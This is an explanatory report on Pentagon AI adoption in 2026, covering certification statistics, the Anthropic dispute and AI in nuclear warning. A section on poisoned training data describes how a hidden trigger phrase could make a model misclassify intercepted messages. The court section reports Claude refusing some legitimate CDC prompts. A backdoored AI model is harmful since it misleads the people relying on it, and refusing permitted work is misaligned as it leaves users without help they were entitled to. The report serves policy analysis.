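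On 1 May the War Department announced that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX (which now owns xAI), would supply AI for its classified networks. Anthropic was not among them, after a dispute over limits on the use of its models. The agreements cover networks for secret data and for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026). The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists intelligence, warfighting and administration as the three areas of use. Hegseth's strategy also orders officials to open intelligence data to AI, and one of its projects aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

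*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. By then it had switched from Claude to other companies' language models. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better and found Grok much faster, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Neither user preference nor speed is a measure of accuracy.

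By November the Pentagon had renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, because President Trump had ordered agencies to replace the term "AI". The new name doesn't mark any technical milestone. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office has also removed most of its leaders' names from its website, and that spokespeople wouldn't confirm who runs the Maven programme.

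### How engineers certify dangerous systems

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, compare this approach with the way engineers certify reactors and aircraft. Engineers first define what a system will do and where, then work out how it could cause harm. A public authority decides how much risk is acceptable. The engineers then write a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system stays within that limit for a specific application in a defined setting. Aviation regulators, for example, approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements.

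The acceptable limit is often a number. One common scale, the safety integrity level, grades a protective system by how often it may fail when needed. For example, a valve that should shut when pressure gets too high may fail up to once in ten times at level 1, but at most once in 10,000 at level 4. The limit can also be a number of deaths. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found modern risk analysis, proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than 100 deaths a year per million people.

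Following Starr, Khlaaf and West think experts should measure a risk and democratic institutions should decide whether to accept it. They don't propose a numerical limit on acceptable risk for targeting software, but they object that AI companies now both measure the risk and decide whether to accept it. They also object to using general benchmarks, such as sets of puzzles, as evidence that a model is fit to gather intelligence or find targets.

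This is a sound objection to certifying a model once for every purpose. It doesn't rule out testing a general-purpose model for one job, such as translating intercepted calls in a given dialect, and Khlaaf and West themselves ask for assessments tied to specific uses. Such tests only help if the Pentagon carries them out, and Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in July that it had given Congress no meaningful details. In her letter, Warren (2026) asks how the department validates AI-generated targeting information and how it compares the accuracy of different companies' models for a given use. She notes that the department's May announcement cited how much staff used AI as evidence of success. One of the eight companies, Reflection, had not yet publicly released a model.

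Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as the standard. They argue that AI fails in ways that differ unpredictably from human failures, so engineers should analyse those failures as they would those of any dangerous machine. That is a good reason to study AI failures separately, but a commander who needs a translation today has to choose between a person and a program, and a limit that neither can meet doesn't help with that choice.

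### The rule of three

Strict limits take a lot of testing to verify. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. It then has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of passing n tests in a row. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below p, testers need enough tests that a system with a failure rate of p would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

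(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. When p is small, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so n must be at least about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 tests without a failure. If the system fails once, they need about 47,000 tests in total.

The exact figures for the four safety integrity levels are:

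| Level | Highest failure rate allowed | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The difference between levels matters at the scale of the Iran war. If software wrongly cleared one in 100 of the 13,000 targets, it would make about 130 mistakes. At one in 10,000, it would make one or two. The war was too small a sample to demonstrate the lower rate. Even 13,000 strikes without a mistake would show only that the error rate was below about 1 in 4,300, and the strikes included one on the school in Minab.

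Running thirty thousand tests is a lot of work, but feasible. If an expert needs ten minutes to judge each answer, the work takes 5,000 hours, or about a month for 31 people. For many jobs a limit of 1 failure in 100 would be enough, and a small team could finish the 299 tests this requires in a few days.

The tests must also resemble real use, which is harder to achieve. Testing a model on thirty thousand sentences from Arabic newspapers reveals little about how it would handle whispered phone calls in Gaza, and an enemy who learns how the software works may change how he talks. When a company replaces the model, the old results no longer prove anything about the new version, although they may suggest which cases to test first. Under Hegseth's 30-day target, the department would have to repeat the tests for every important use in less than a month, or use the new model without them.

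### Poisoned training data

Tests of this kind can also miss poisoning, in which an attacker sabotages a model by planting examples in its training data. Suppose someone publishes thousands of web pages in which a rare phrase always appears beside a claim that a certain radio frequency is civilian, and a developer copies them into the training data along with much of the rest of the web. The model then behaves normally until an intercepted message contains the phrase, when it labels the sender harmless. If the phrase appears in one ordinary message in a million, 30,000 random tests have about a 3% chance of including it.

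Khlaaf and colleagues cite research by Nicholas Carlini and others on how attackers can guarantee that malicious examples end up in data collected from the web. Attackers could also corrupt training through the people who label data or rate a model's answers. Military engineers normally guard against this with traceability, a record of where every part of a system came from. The makers of commercial models can't keep such a record for billions of web pages and a scattered workforce.

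Running a military copy of a commercial model on a closed network prevents outsiders from querying that copy. But the copy still inherits whatever the training data put into the commercial model, and an enemy can practise attacks on the public version. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore argue that military models may need to be kept entirely separate from commercial ones.

Critics cite researchers' demonstrations of model poisoning, but no case of an enemy poisoning a model in military service. The risk is still serious for targeting, because a successful attack would produce errors where the enemy wanted them. Those errors wouldn't be independent, so the rule of three would make the model seem more reliable than it is.

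### Personal data

Developers train commercial models on text about real people, some of it scraped from the web or bought from data brokers. Attackers can sometimes recover that text from a model's answers, without access to its internal settings. Deleting a person's data afterwards may not help. Khlaaf and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which attackers reconstructed deleted records with high accuracy from the changes the deletion made to the model.

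Critics fear that commercial models trained on personal data could link advertising data to target lists. A hostile state could use a widely available model to draw conclusions about the people in its training data, and a government could use one to get around the need for a warrant. Warren also asks whether the Pentagon uses AI to analyse the commercial data sets it regularly buys, which include information about Americans.

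Khlaaf and colleagues' remedy, removing personal data from a model's training, would not have prevented one of their own examples. They describe people who identified strangers by connecting face-recognition software to a language model. The software found web pages showing the stranger's face, and the model extracted the person's name and job from those pages. The model didn't need to be trained on this information because it could read the pages when it needed them. Restrictions on the sale of data and on face recognition would have been more useful.

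The data that staff enter is a separate concern. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's AI chief, compared typing something into a public chatbot to publishing it. GenAI.mil was partly a response to this concern, and OpenAI doesn't train its models on what staff enter in the military version of ChatGPT. The objection to exposing personal data is also mainly about privacy and security, and it would remain even if the models never made a mistake.

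### What counts as "safety"

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that policymakers have worried about the wrong military danger. In 2023 and 2024, much of the debate was about whether a model could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Almost no model at the time had been trained with that much computation, so the rule did not cover the models that armed forces were trying out for intelligence and targeting.

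The critics are right that a threshold based on computing power is a poor way to find dangerous military uses, because a small model can put a civilian on a target list. Their claim that concern about biological weapons has hidden the danger of AI targeting is harder to support now, because Minab and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made military use front-page news in 2026. Governments can also regulate both dangers, and the paper doesn't show that less attention to biological weapons would have led to more attention to targeting.

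Khlaaf and West extend the complaint to the industry's vocabulary. They accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", meaning that the companies borrow established engineering terms and give them looser definitions:

| Term | In safety engineering | In AI companies' usage, according to Khlaaf and West |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keeping a system from harming people or its surroundings | Often, making a model follow human intentions or limiting what it can do |
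| Safety case | Evidence that a system meets a risk limit that someone has already set | Sometimes the basis for choosing the limit |
| Red-teaming | A realistic mock attack, to see whether an organisation detects it and responds | Prompting a model to see whether it produces harmful output |

The change in meaning matters if a military buyer hears a familiar term and assumes that the supplier has done the work it usually implies. A company may, for instance, promise a model that won't "cause large-scale catastrophe" without saying what would count as one or how low the probability must be. Khlaaf and West don't document an official who was misled in this way, and a company may reasonably use a word differently in its own field. But Hegseth's strategy is similarly loose. The only AI failure he weighs against speed is "imperfect alignment", a term that usually concerns a model's aims and would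 not normally cover a mistranslated phone call. The public text requires measures of speed, usage and "mission impact", but sets no maximum error rate for any use.

### Is most of the work paperwork?

The companies and the Pentagon can answer that most military work has little to do with targeting. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the vast majority of it is unclassified and largely involves routine documents in areas such as personnel, logistics and contracting. The Pentagon's AI office moved its policy search tool to GenAI.mil in June (CDAO, 2026). Staff have also used the platform to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

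This is probably right about the volume of work. Use also seems light for the number of users. By May, 1.3 million people had sent about 57 million prompts, or about 44 each in more than five months, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). People who used GenAI.mil so little were unlikely to have handed over much of their judgement to it.

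But a clerical task can have serious consequences if its output goes into a target file. In Israel, the translation of a call nearly put someone on a list because of a word that can mean "payment". The false report about the Chinese ship became more convincing when the analyst asked AI to put it into the standard format. In October the Pentagon also launched a trial of AI for managing classified information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). A mistake there could expose a secret or keep a warning from an officer who needs it.

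Errors in small tasks can also add up. If a file passes through four programs that are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, all four will be right only about 81% of the time. It therefore makes more sense to base limits on where an output goes than on whether the task seems administrative.

### Would purpose-built models do better?

Khlaaf and colleagues concede that models built only for the military would still make mistakes, and that attackers could still extract their data. Lavender, the Air Force's experimental target finder and the Patriot were all built for military use, and all made identification errors. A ban based on errors alone would have to cover these systems too.

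The makers of a purpose-built system can more easily prove that it works, because they can choose and record its training data and restrict its inputs so that 30,000 tests cover a large part of them. These advantages help only if the armed forces use them, and a few hundred checks of Lavender's output reportedly led officers to stop examining its reasons. Khlaaf and colleagues leave open whether military models would be more accurate, and recommend that governments find out.

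### Retrieval, citations and field testing

Another reply is that engineers can reduce the errors. GenAI.mil lets a model search the web or documents the user supplies and base its answer on what it finds. If the answer includes citations, a reviewer can check it quickly.

The check is still necessary with these methods. The chatbot in the Chinese ship case reportedly had intercepts to work from and still got the cargo wrong. A citation helps a reader catch a misreading only if they open the source. Web searches can also return false reports, including ones an enemy has planted.

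Hegseth's strategy relies heavily on field experimentation, in which operators get new tools early and report problems within days. This will reveal some faults much faster than a laboratory would, such as mistakes in travel forms, which operators discover when the forms are returned. But they may never learn that a model added a false detail to an intelligence summary, particularly if nobody investigates who died in a strike. User feedback is therefore most useful for tasks where mistakes matter least, so testing a model for targeting requires cases whose answers the testers already know.

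### Rivals and the cost of waiting

Supporters of rapid adoption also argue that restraint would give China and Russia an advantage. Cameron Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", though he was answering calls to slow AI development in general. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) makes the milder argument that people who defend the country should have the best tools available and that AI with proper safeguards can help deter enemies.

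Khlaaf and West reply that unreliable and easily sabotaged software could itself put the United States at a disadvantage. They add that American engineers developed their risk limits for nuclear technology during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so competition doesn't make limits impossible. Neither side has measured the net effect. The pace of strikes in Iran shows a real gain in speed, but it doesn't show how many strikes served a military purpose or how much worse a slower campaign would have gone.

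Timing is a problem for the critics. Khlaaf and West accept that agreeing on risk limits can take years or decades, while commercial models change every few months. A rival that skipped the process could field many generations of models in that time. The delay would do less harm if it applied only to outputs that can lead to an attack, and the Pentagon could set provisional limits for those uses without waiting for agreement on all the others. Fear of falling behind is a reason to test quickly but a poor reason to skip testing, because a commander who doesn't know a tool's error rate can't tell whether the tool is an advantage.

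## What followed when Anthropic called its models too unreliable for autonomous weapons?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its main public reason for refusing the weapons use was that the models weren't reliable enough. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and moved its work to competitors. Each side has so far won one of the two resulting court cases. The dispute was mostly about who may limit a model's use, and it didn't settle whether Claude was reliable enough for the work it was already doing, which reportedly included identifying targets in Iran.

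### Two refusals with different reasons

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon's terms had always excluded both uses. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most restrictions but kept those on these two uses, according to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In January Hegseth ordered officials to write an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

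In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons can't be trusted to show the judgement of trained troops. But he didn't oppose them in principle, and thought they might prove critical to national defence. He said the Pentagon hadn't accepted his offer of joint research to make the models more reliable.

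Amodei's statement opposed mass surveillance on different grounds. The US government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A more accurate model would do this better, so the objection to surveillance grows stronger as AI improves, while the objection to autonomous weapons grows weaker. Amodei did not say what test result or error rate would lead Anthropic to lift its restriction on weapons. Fast Company's *Anthropic’s autonomous weapons stance could prove out of step with modern war* (2026) warned that the restriction "may not survive the future".

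The two grounds overlap a little. Anthropic also told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, a reliability concern. In a January essay, Amodei had called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". A more reliable model might not have ended the dispute, because a government could abuse a reliable weapon too.

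### The Pentagon's response

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other Claude as essential.

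On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Amodei by email, called him "a liar" with a "God complex".

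Michael set out the official justification in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the military would depend on a black box controlled by a hostile party. The evidence contradicts much of this. Anthropic showed that it can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and can't see what military users type. The government didn't rebut either point. Anthropic's two restrictions were contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

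Another of Michael's complaints is stronger. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, treated this as an offer of flexibility, but a commander under attack could reasonably find it unworkable to phone a supplier for permission.

### Two designations, two courts

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief. The company therefore sued in two courts on 9 March:

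| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Interim ruling | Judge suspended it on 26 March | Judges left it in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by 2–1 (25 September) |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The law at issue concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national security system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She also noted that the government was still discussing the use of Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for sensitive work. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

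The appeals court gave the government much more latitude. In April it declined to interfere with military purchasing "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

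Katsas was also worried about reliability, since a model that refuses a proper request has failed its user. There is a small precedent from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. The military's version had fewer restrictions, and its built-in monitor could record risky prompts but couldn't block them.

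At a hearing in May, two of the three appeals judges had suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools, together with the government's distrust of the supplier, could justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Unpredictability alone can't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic, because the government conceded in the San Francisco case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

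On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse says the full court will probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favored the executive. The request was still pending on 20 November. Until the court acts, the second designation stands, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of the contracts it covers. Neither case required judges to decide whether Claude could safely control a weapon.

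### Rival models, and Claude in Iran

OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. The Pentagon maintained that Anthropic's restrictions were unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered both uses. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" reportedly included in that agreement "safety theater". Some OpenAI and Google employees nevertheless filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court.

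Vincent reported that by September the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Anthropic's refusal changed which models the military used but did not settle whether any of them were fit for weapons. Amodei had warned about frontier AI systems in general, so if he was right, his warning applies to the replacements too.

The Pentagon couldn't replace Claude immediately. Hours after Trump's order, US Central Command used it in the first strikes on Iran for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). This apparently broke neither of Anthropic's restrictions, because officers made the formal decisions to strike.

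### Can a model be fit to advise but not to act?

Khlaaf thinks Anthropic's position is inconsistent. She argues that if its models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they are also too unreliable for decision support, because often the only difference is a person prone to automation bias. She also accuses the company of "safety theater", the phrase Amodei used about OpenAI.

Anthropic's implicit answer is that trained people supply the judgement a model lacks. Whether that is enough depends on how many of the model's errors they catch. Suppose a model wrongly identifies a target in a share e of cases, and the military will accept wrongful attacks in at most a share L of them. An autonomous weapon acts on every error, so the model is too unreliable for it if e is greater than L. If a reviewer catches a share c of the errors, the share that gets through is e × (1 − c). Decision support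 then meets the same limit only if:

c ≥ 1 − L/e

| Model's error rate compared with the limit | Share of errors reviewers must catch |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 9% |
| 2 times | 50% |
| 10 times | 90% |
| 100 times | 99% |

A hurried reviewer who catches a tenth of a model's errors can make up for an error rate up to about 11% above the limit, so with such reviewers Khlaaf is nearly right. A careful reviewer who catches half can make up for an error rate up to twice the limit. Anthropic's admission alone therefore doesn't establish her conclusion, which also depends on how often the model errs and how well people check it.

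The calculation assumes that the model does the same task in both roles, which often isn't true. An autonomous weapon may have to identify a moving vehicle from a damaged video feed in seconds, while an assistant may have minutes to summarise a written report. The model could be much more accurate at the second task. But decision support can do more damage by handling more targets. If it handles 100 times as many as an autonomous weapon, it could cause more wrongful attacks even if reviewers caught 95% of its errors.

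Anthropic would have difficulty showing that its line between decision support and autonomous weapons is safe. Amodei's statement gives no error rate for either role, and the company can't see how carefully officers check Claude's output. Its terms depend on whether a person approves an attack, but that approval adds safety only to the extent that the person checks carefully. A summary that an analyst compares with the original documents is much safer than a target that an officer approves in 20 seconds, yet both count as decision support under the terms.

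Khlaaf also says Anthropic has proposed autonomous drone swarms. That would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement unless a person had to approve each attack.

### Who should decide that a model is reliable enough?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and Michael called its position "undemocratic". They have a good case on questions of policy, such as whether the United States should ever use autonomous weapons, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company.

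Their argument is weaker on reliability. The law determines which attacks a commander may order, but it doesn't affect whether a model can tell a tank from a bus. An "any lawful use" clause therefore doesn't settle whether the model is fit for a particular lawful use. A manufacturer that refuses to certify a cargo plane for a heavier load is describing the plane's limits, and the air force can still decide where to fly it.

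Anthropic defends its restrictions in similar terms. Amodei told Michael in an email on 15 January that they came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He later wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and that it would help with the move to another supplier. It is hard to describe Anthropic's position as a veto when it has offered to leave, especially since competitors are willing to take over.

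But Anthropic doesn't have all the evidence either. Before the military uses each new Claude model, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test it on prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with people's. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests. It knows more about how Claude tends to fail, while the Pentagon knows more about how Claude performs on military work. Both also have reasons to be biased, since Anthropic sells the model and the Pentagon wants to deploy AI quickly.

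Lawfare argues that Congress should make the rules for military AI, so that they don't depend on a quarrel between a defence secretary and a chief executive. Congress could set the acceptable error rate, require independent tests and make suppliers disclose known failures. A supplier's warning would then count as evidence even if the company wasn't willing to lose the contract over it.

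## Why do critics treat nuclear command as a special case?

Nobody can test a nuclear warning system on a real nuclear attack, and a leader who receives a false warning may have only minutes to discover the mistake. An enemy may also try to deceive the system, and no one can call back a ballistic missile after launch. Critics therefore want tighter limits on AI in nuclear command than in ordinary targeting. Hardly anyone proposes letting AI order a launch, and the dispute is about whether it should help detect attacks, interpret intelligence and advise leaders.

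Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, used a chatbot to search for recent writing on the subject. Excluding work by or about the US military, he found that most of it was negative, largely because of fears about accidental escalation. His search doesn't show whether those fears are justified.

### From sensor to launch

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, follows the American system through an imagined Russian attack. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of launch, and ground radars then track the missile. Officers compare the signals and judge whether they show a real attack. If the evidence holds up, they hold a series of conferences over secure links, first to assess the warning and later for the president and senior commanders to discuss a response.

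Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. A military aide stays nearby with a briefcase of war plans, and the president confirms his identity with codes from a card. Military staff then turn his choice into a short encrypted message and send it to missile silos, submarines and bombers. Two people must act together to carry out the order, and electronic locks keep most of the weapons from arming without the right code.

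A missile launched from another continent would give 15 to 30 minutes' warning, and one from a nearby submarine perhaps only a few. All the steps have to fit into that time if the president wants to respond before the missile lands.

AI has a different place at each step:

| Step | AI's place in the American system |
|---|---|
| Detection | Software already filters sensor data, and developers have worked on machine learning that rejects false missile tracks |
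| Assessment | The Pentagon is exploring AI that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data |
| Conference and advice | Strategic Command sees a role for AI in modelling options |
| Decision to launch | US policy reserves this for the president |
| Sending the order | Analysts suggest AI could route messages around jamming and cyberattacks |
| Final checks and launch | US policy requires human action, though AI might help to detect forged or faulty orders |

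US Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, has described its plans for AI in general terms. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told the Senate in 2025 that AI would speed up human decisions but remain subordinate to people. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, said AI could detect signs of change long before an analyst would, but wouldn't replace people in key decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) sees growing international agreement that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch.

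It is less clear how much AI the system already contains. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, think it highly likely that the United States has begun adding advanced AI. They expect it mainly in warning and decision support, and then in targeting. They cite, among other evidence, OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with the American agencies and laboratories responsible for nuclear weapons. But the companies describe that work as research and risk assessment, so it reveals little about warning systems. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, wrote that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work on protecting NC3 from cyberattacks continued.

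AI could also affect nuclear decisions without anyone formally adding it to NC3. Saltini and colleagues explain that most NC3 systems also support conventional operations. A language model that summarises intelligence for a conventional war could therefore shape what officers believe when a nuclear warning arrives. Isabelle Williams similarly argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that human control means little if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or if AI speeds up events so much that leaders need it to keep up.

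American policy partly covers this by promising a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre, of the think tank CNAS, ask in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024) which actions count. An officer might read an algorithm's recommendation to the president without looking at the data behind it, in which case a person would be present at every step without anyone having checked the warning.

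### Russia and China

The best-known automated system is Russia's Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built in the 1980s. Once someone switches it on, it monitors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet (now Russian) territory. If it detects them and then receives no signal from senior commanders, it passes launch authority to a fairly junior officer in a bunker. So even Perimeter, as outsiders describe it, leaves the last step to a person. Russian officials said in 2011 that it was ready for combat and in 2018 that they had improved it.

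Perimeter was supposed to make a hasty launch less likely. Soviet leaders who trusted it could wait for better information, because they knew retaliation would follow even if they died. Perimeter also responds to explosions, which are much harder to misread than a light on a satellite image. But an accident or a broken communications link could put the decision in the hands of someone who knows very little about what has happened.

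Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Russia could in principle send it on patrol before anyone had decided to attack, and would then depend on the drone's software and communications. Depp and Scharre recall that in 2017 a small US Army drone flew more than 600 miles, from Arizona to Denver, after its operators lost contact.

Much less is known about China. Saltini and colleagues describe its NC3 as far simpler than the American or Russian systems. China doesn't have to fit new technology around Cold War equipment, so it could adopt AI faster, but that isn't evidence that it has. China's 2024 agreement with the United States on human control of launches didn't address AI in warning or intelligence.

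### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had fed a training scenario into the live warning computers. Officers called a threat assessment conference and fighter aircraft took off, but the satellites and radars showed no missiles. Hays notes that the alert never advanced to a missile attack conference.

On 3 June 1980 the screens again showed missiles, in numbers that kept changing and differed between command centres. Bomber crews started their engines, but officers again found nothing on the sensors. A cheap computer chip had failed. The system continually sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip had replaced some of the zeros with 2s. The fault returned three days later.

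The third alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. It had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the heat of rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction because he thought five missiles were far too few for a real attack and the ground radars hadn't picked any up.

AI caused none of these alarms, and it might have helped with the first two. A program that compared the screens with the raw sensor data could have found the mismatch in seconds, though much simpler error-checking could have too. But in the Soviet case, an image classifier trained without images of sunlight on clouds from that angle might well have made the same mistake.

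The 1979 alarm is the most worrying for anyone who wants AI to summarise the evidence. The false attack looked realistic because exercise planners had designed it that way. Officers found that it was false by checking the satellites and radars separately. If they had seen only a program's combined assessment of all the data, an error in the program could have misled them about every sensor at once.

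Petrov's case shows the value of context, but his reasoning isn't a safe general rule, because an enemy might begin with only a few missiles aimed at leaders and command posts.

### Why nuclear warning is hard to automate

Developers have no data from a nuclear war on which to train a model, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out. They do have records of missile tests, space launches and conventional missile strikes, from which a model can learn what a rocket looks like. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles. But a model can't learn from these records what the first minutes of a nuclear war look like, or whether a particular launch is a test, a conventional strike or the start of such a war. Agahi thinks identifying the kind of launch depends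 on political and military context that AI may lack.

The enemy may also try to mislead the system. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, warn that an adversary could use AI to disrupt sensor data or orders. Leaders could also mistake a cyberattack on part of NC3 for the start of a larger attack, or blame the wrong country for it. In Hays's scenario, the attacker has spent months trying to poison the data used to train American AI. Ordinary targeting systems face deception too, but their users can learn from earlier attempts, while a state planning a nuclear attack would have good reason not to use its most effective deception until the attack itself.

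New weapons make old data less useful. A hypersonic glide vehicle manoeuvres on its way to the target, so its path differs from that of the ballistic missiles in older records. It is also harder to track, which could leave less time to correct a mistake.

The shortage of time is partly a matter of policy. A president could retaliate as soon as sensors confirm a large attack, wait for the first nuclear explosion, or wait until the attack is over. The United States deliberately doesn't reveal which it would do. A president who waited for an explosion couldn't start a war over a false alarm, whether or not the warning system used AI. Waiting might mean losing many land-based missiles and perhaps the leadership, but submarines at sea would probably survive to retaliate.

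Commanders can recall bombers, but they can't recall or disable a ballistic missile in flight, so a mistaken launch could not be corrected. For this reason, American engineers work to an "always/never" standard, under which the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never go off without that order. Warning systems involve a similar conflict, because a filter strict enough to remove every false alarm might also screen out warnings of a real attack.

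### Why an alarm would probably be false

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even an excellent warning system would produce mostly false alarms. In an invented example, the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. The system detects practically every attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Bayes' rule then gives:

chance that an alarm is real = 0.000001 ÷ (0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 1%

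About 99 alarms in 100 would be false. Ignoring one would still be wrong, because a 1% chance of a nuclear attack is about 10,000 times the usual daily risk. The sensible response is to look for other evidence.

The United States requires two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radars, to confirm an attack. Suppose a second sensor detects attacks as well as the first and has the same false-alarm rate. Its value depends on how often the two make the same mistake:

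| How often the second sensor repeats a false alarm from the first | Days on which both give a false alarm | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 time in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 time in 100 | 1 in 1 million | 50% |
| 1 time in 10,000 (fully independent) | 1 in 100 million | 99% |

If one AI program processes the data from both sensors, the two readings are more likely to be wrong in the same way, and much of the benefit of having two sensors could be lost. Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should use two AI systems with different algorithms and different training data. That would help only to the extent that the two systems failed in different circumstances.

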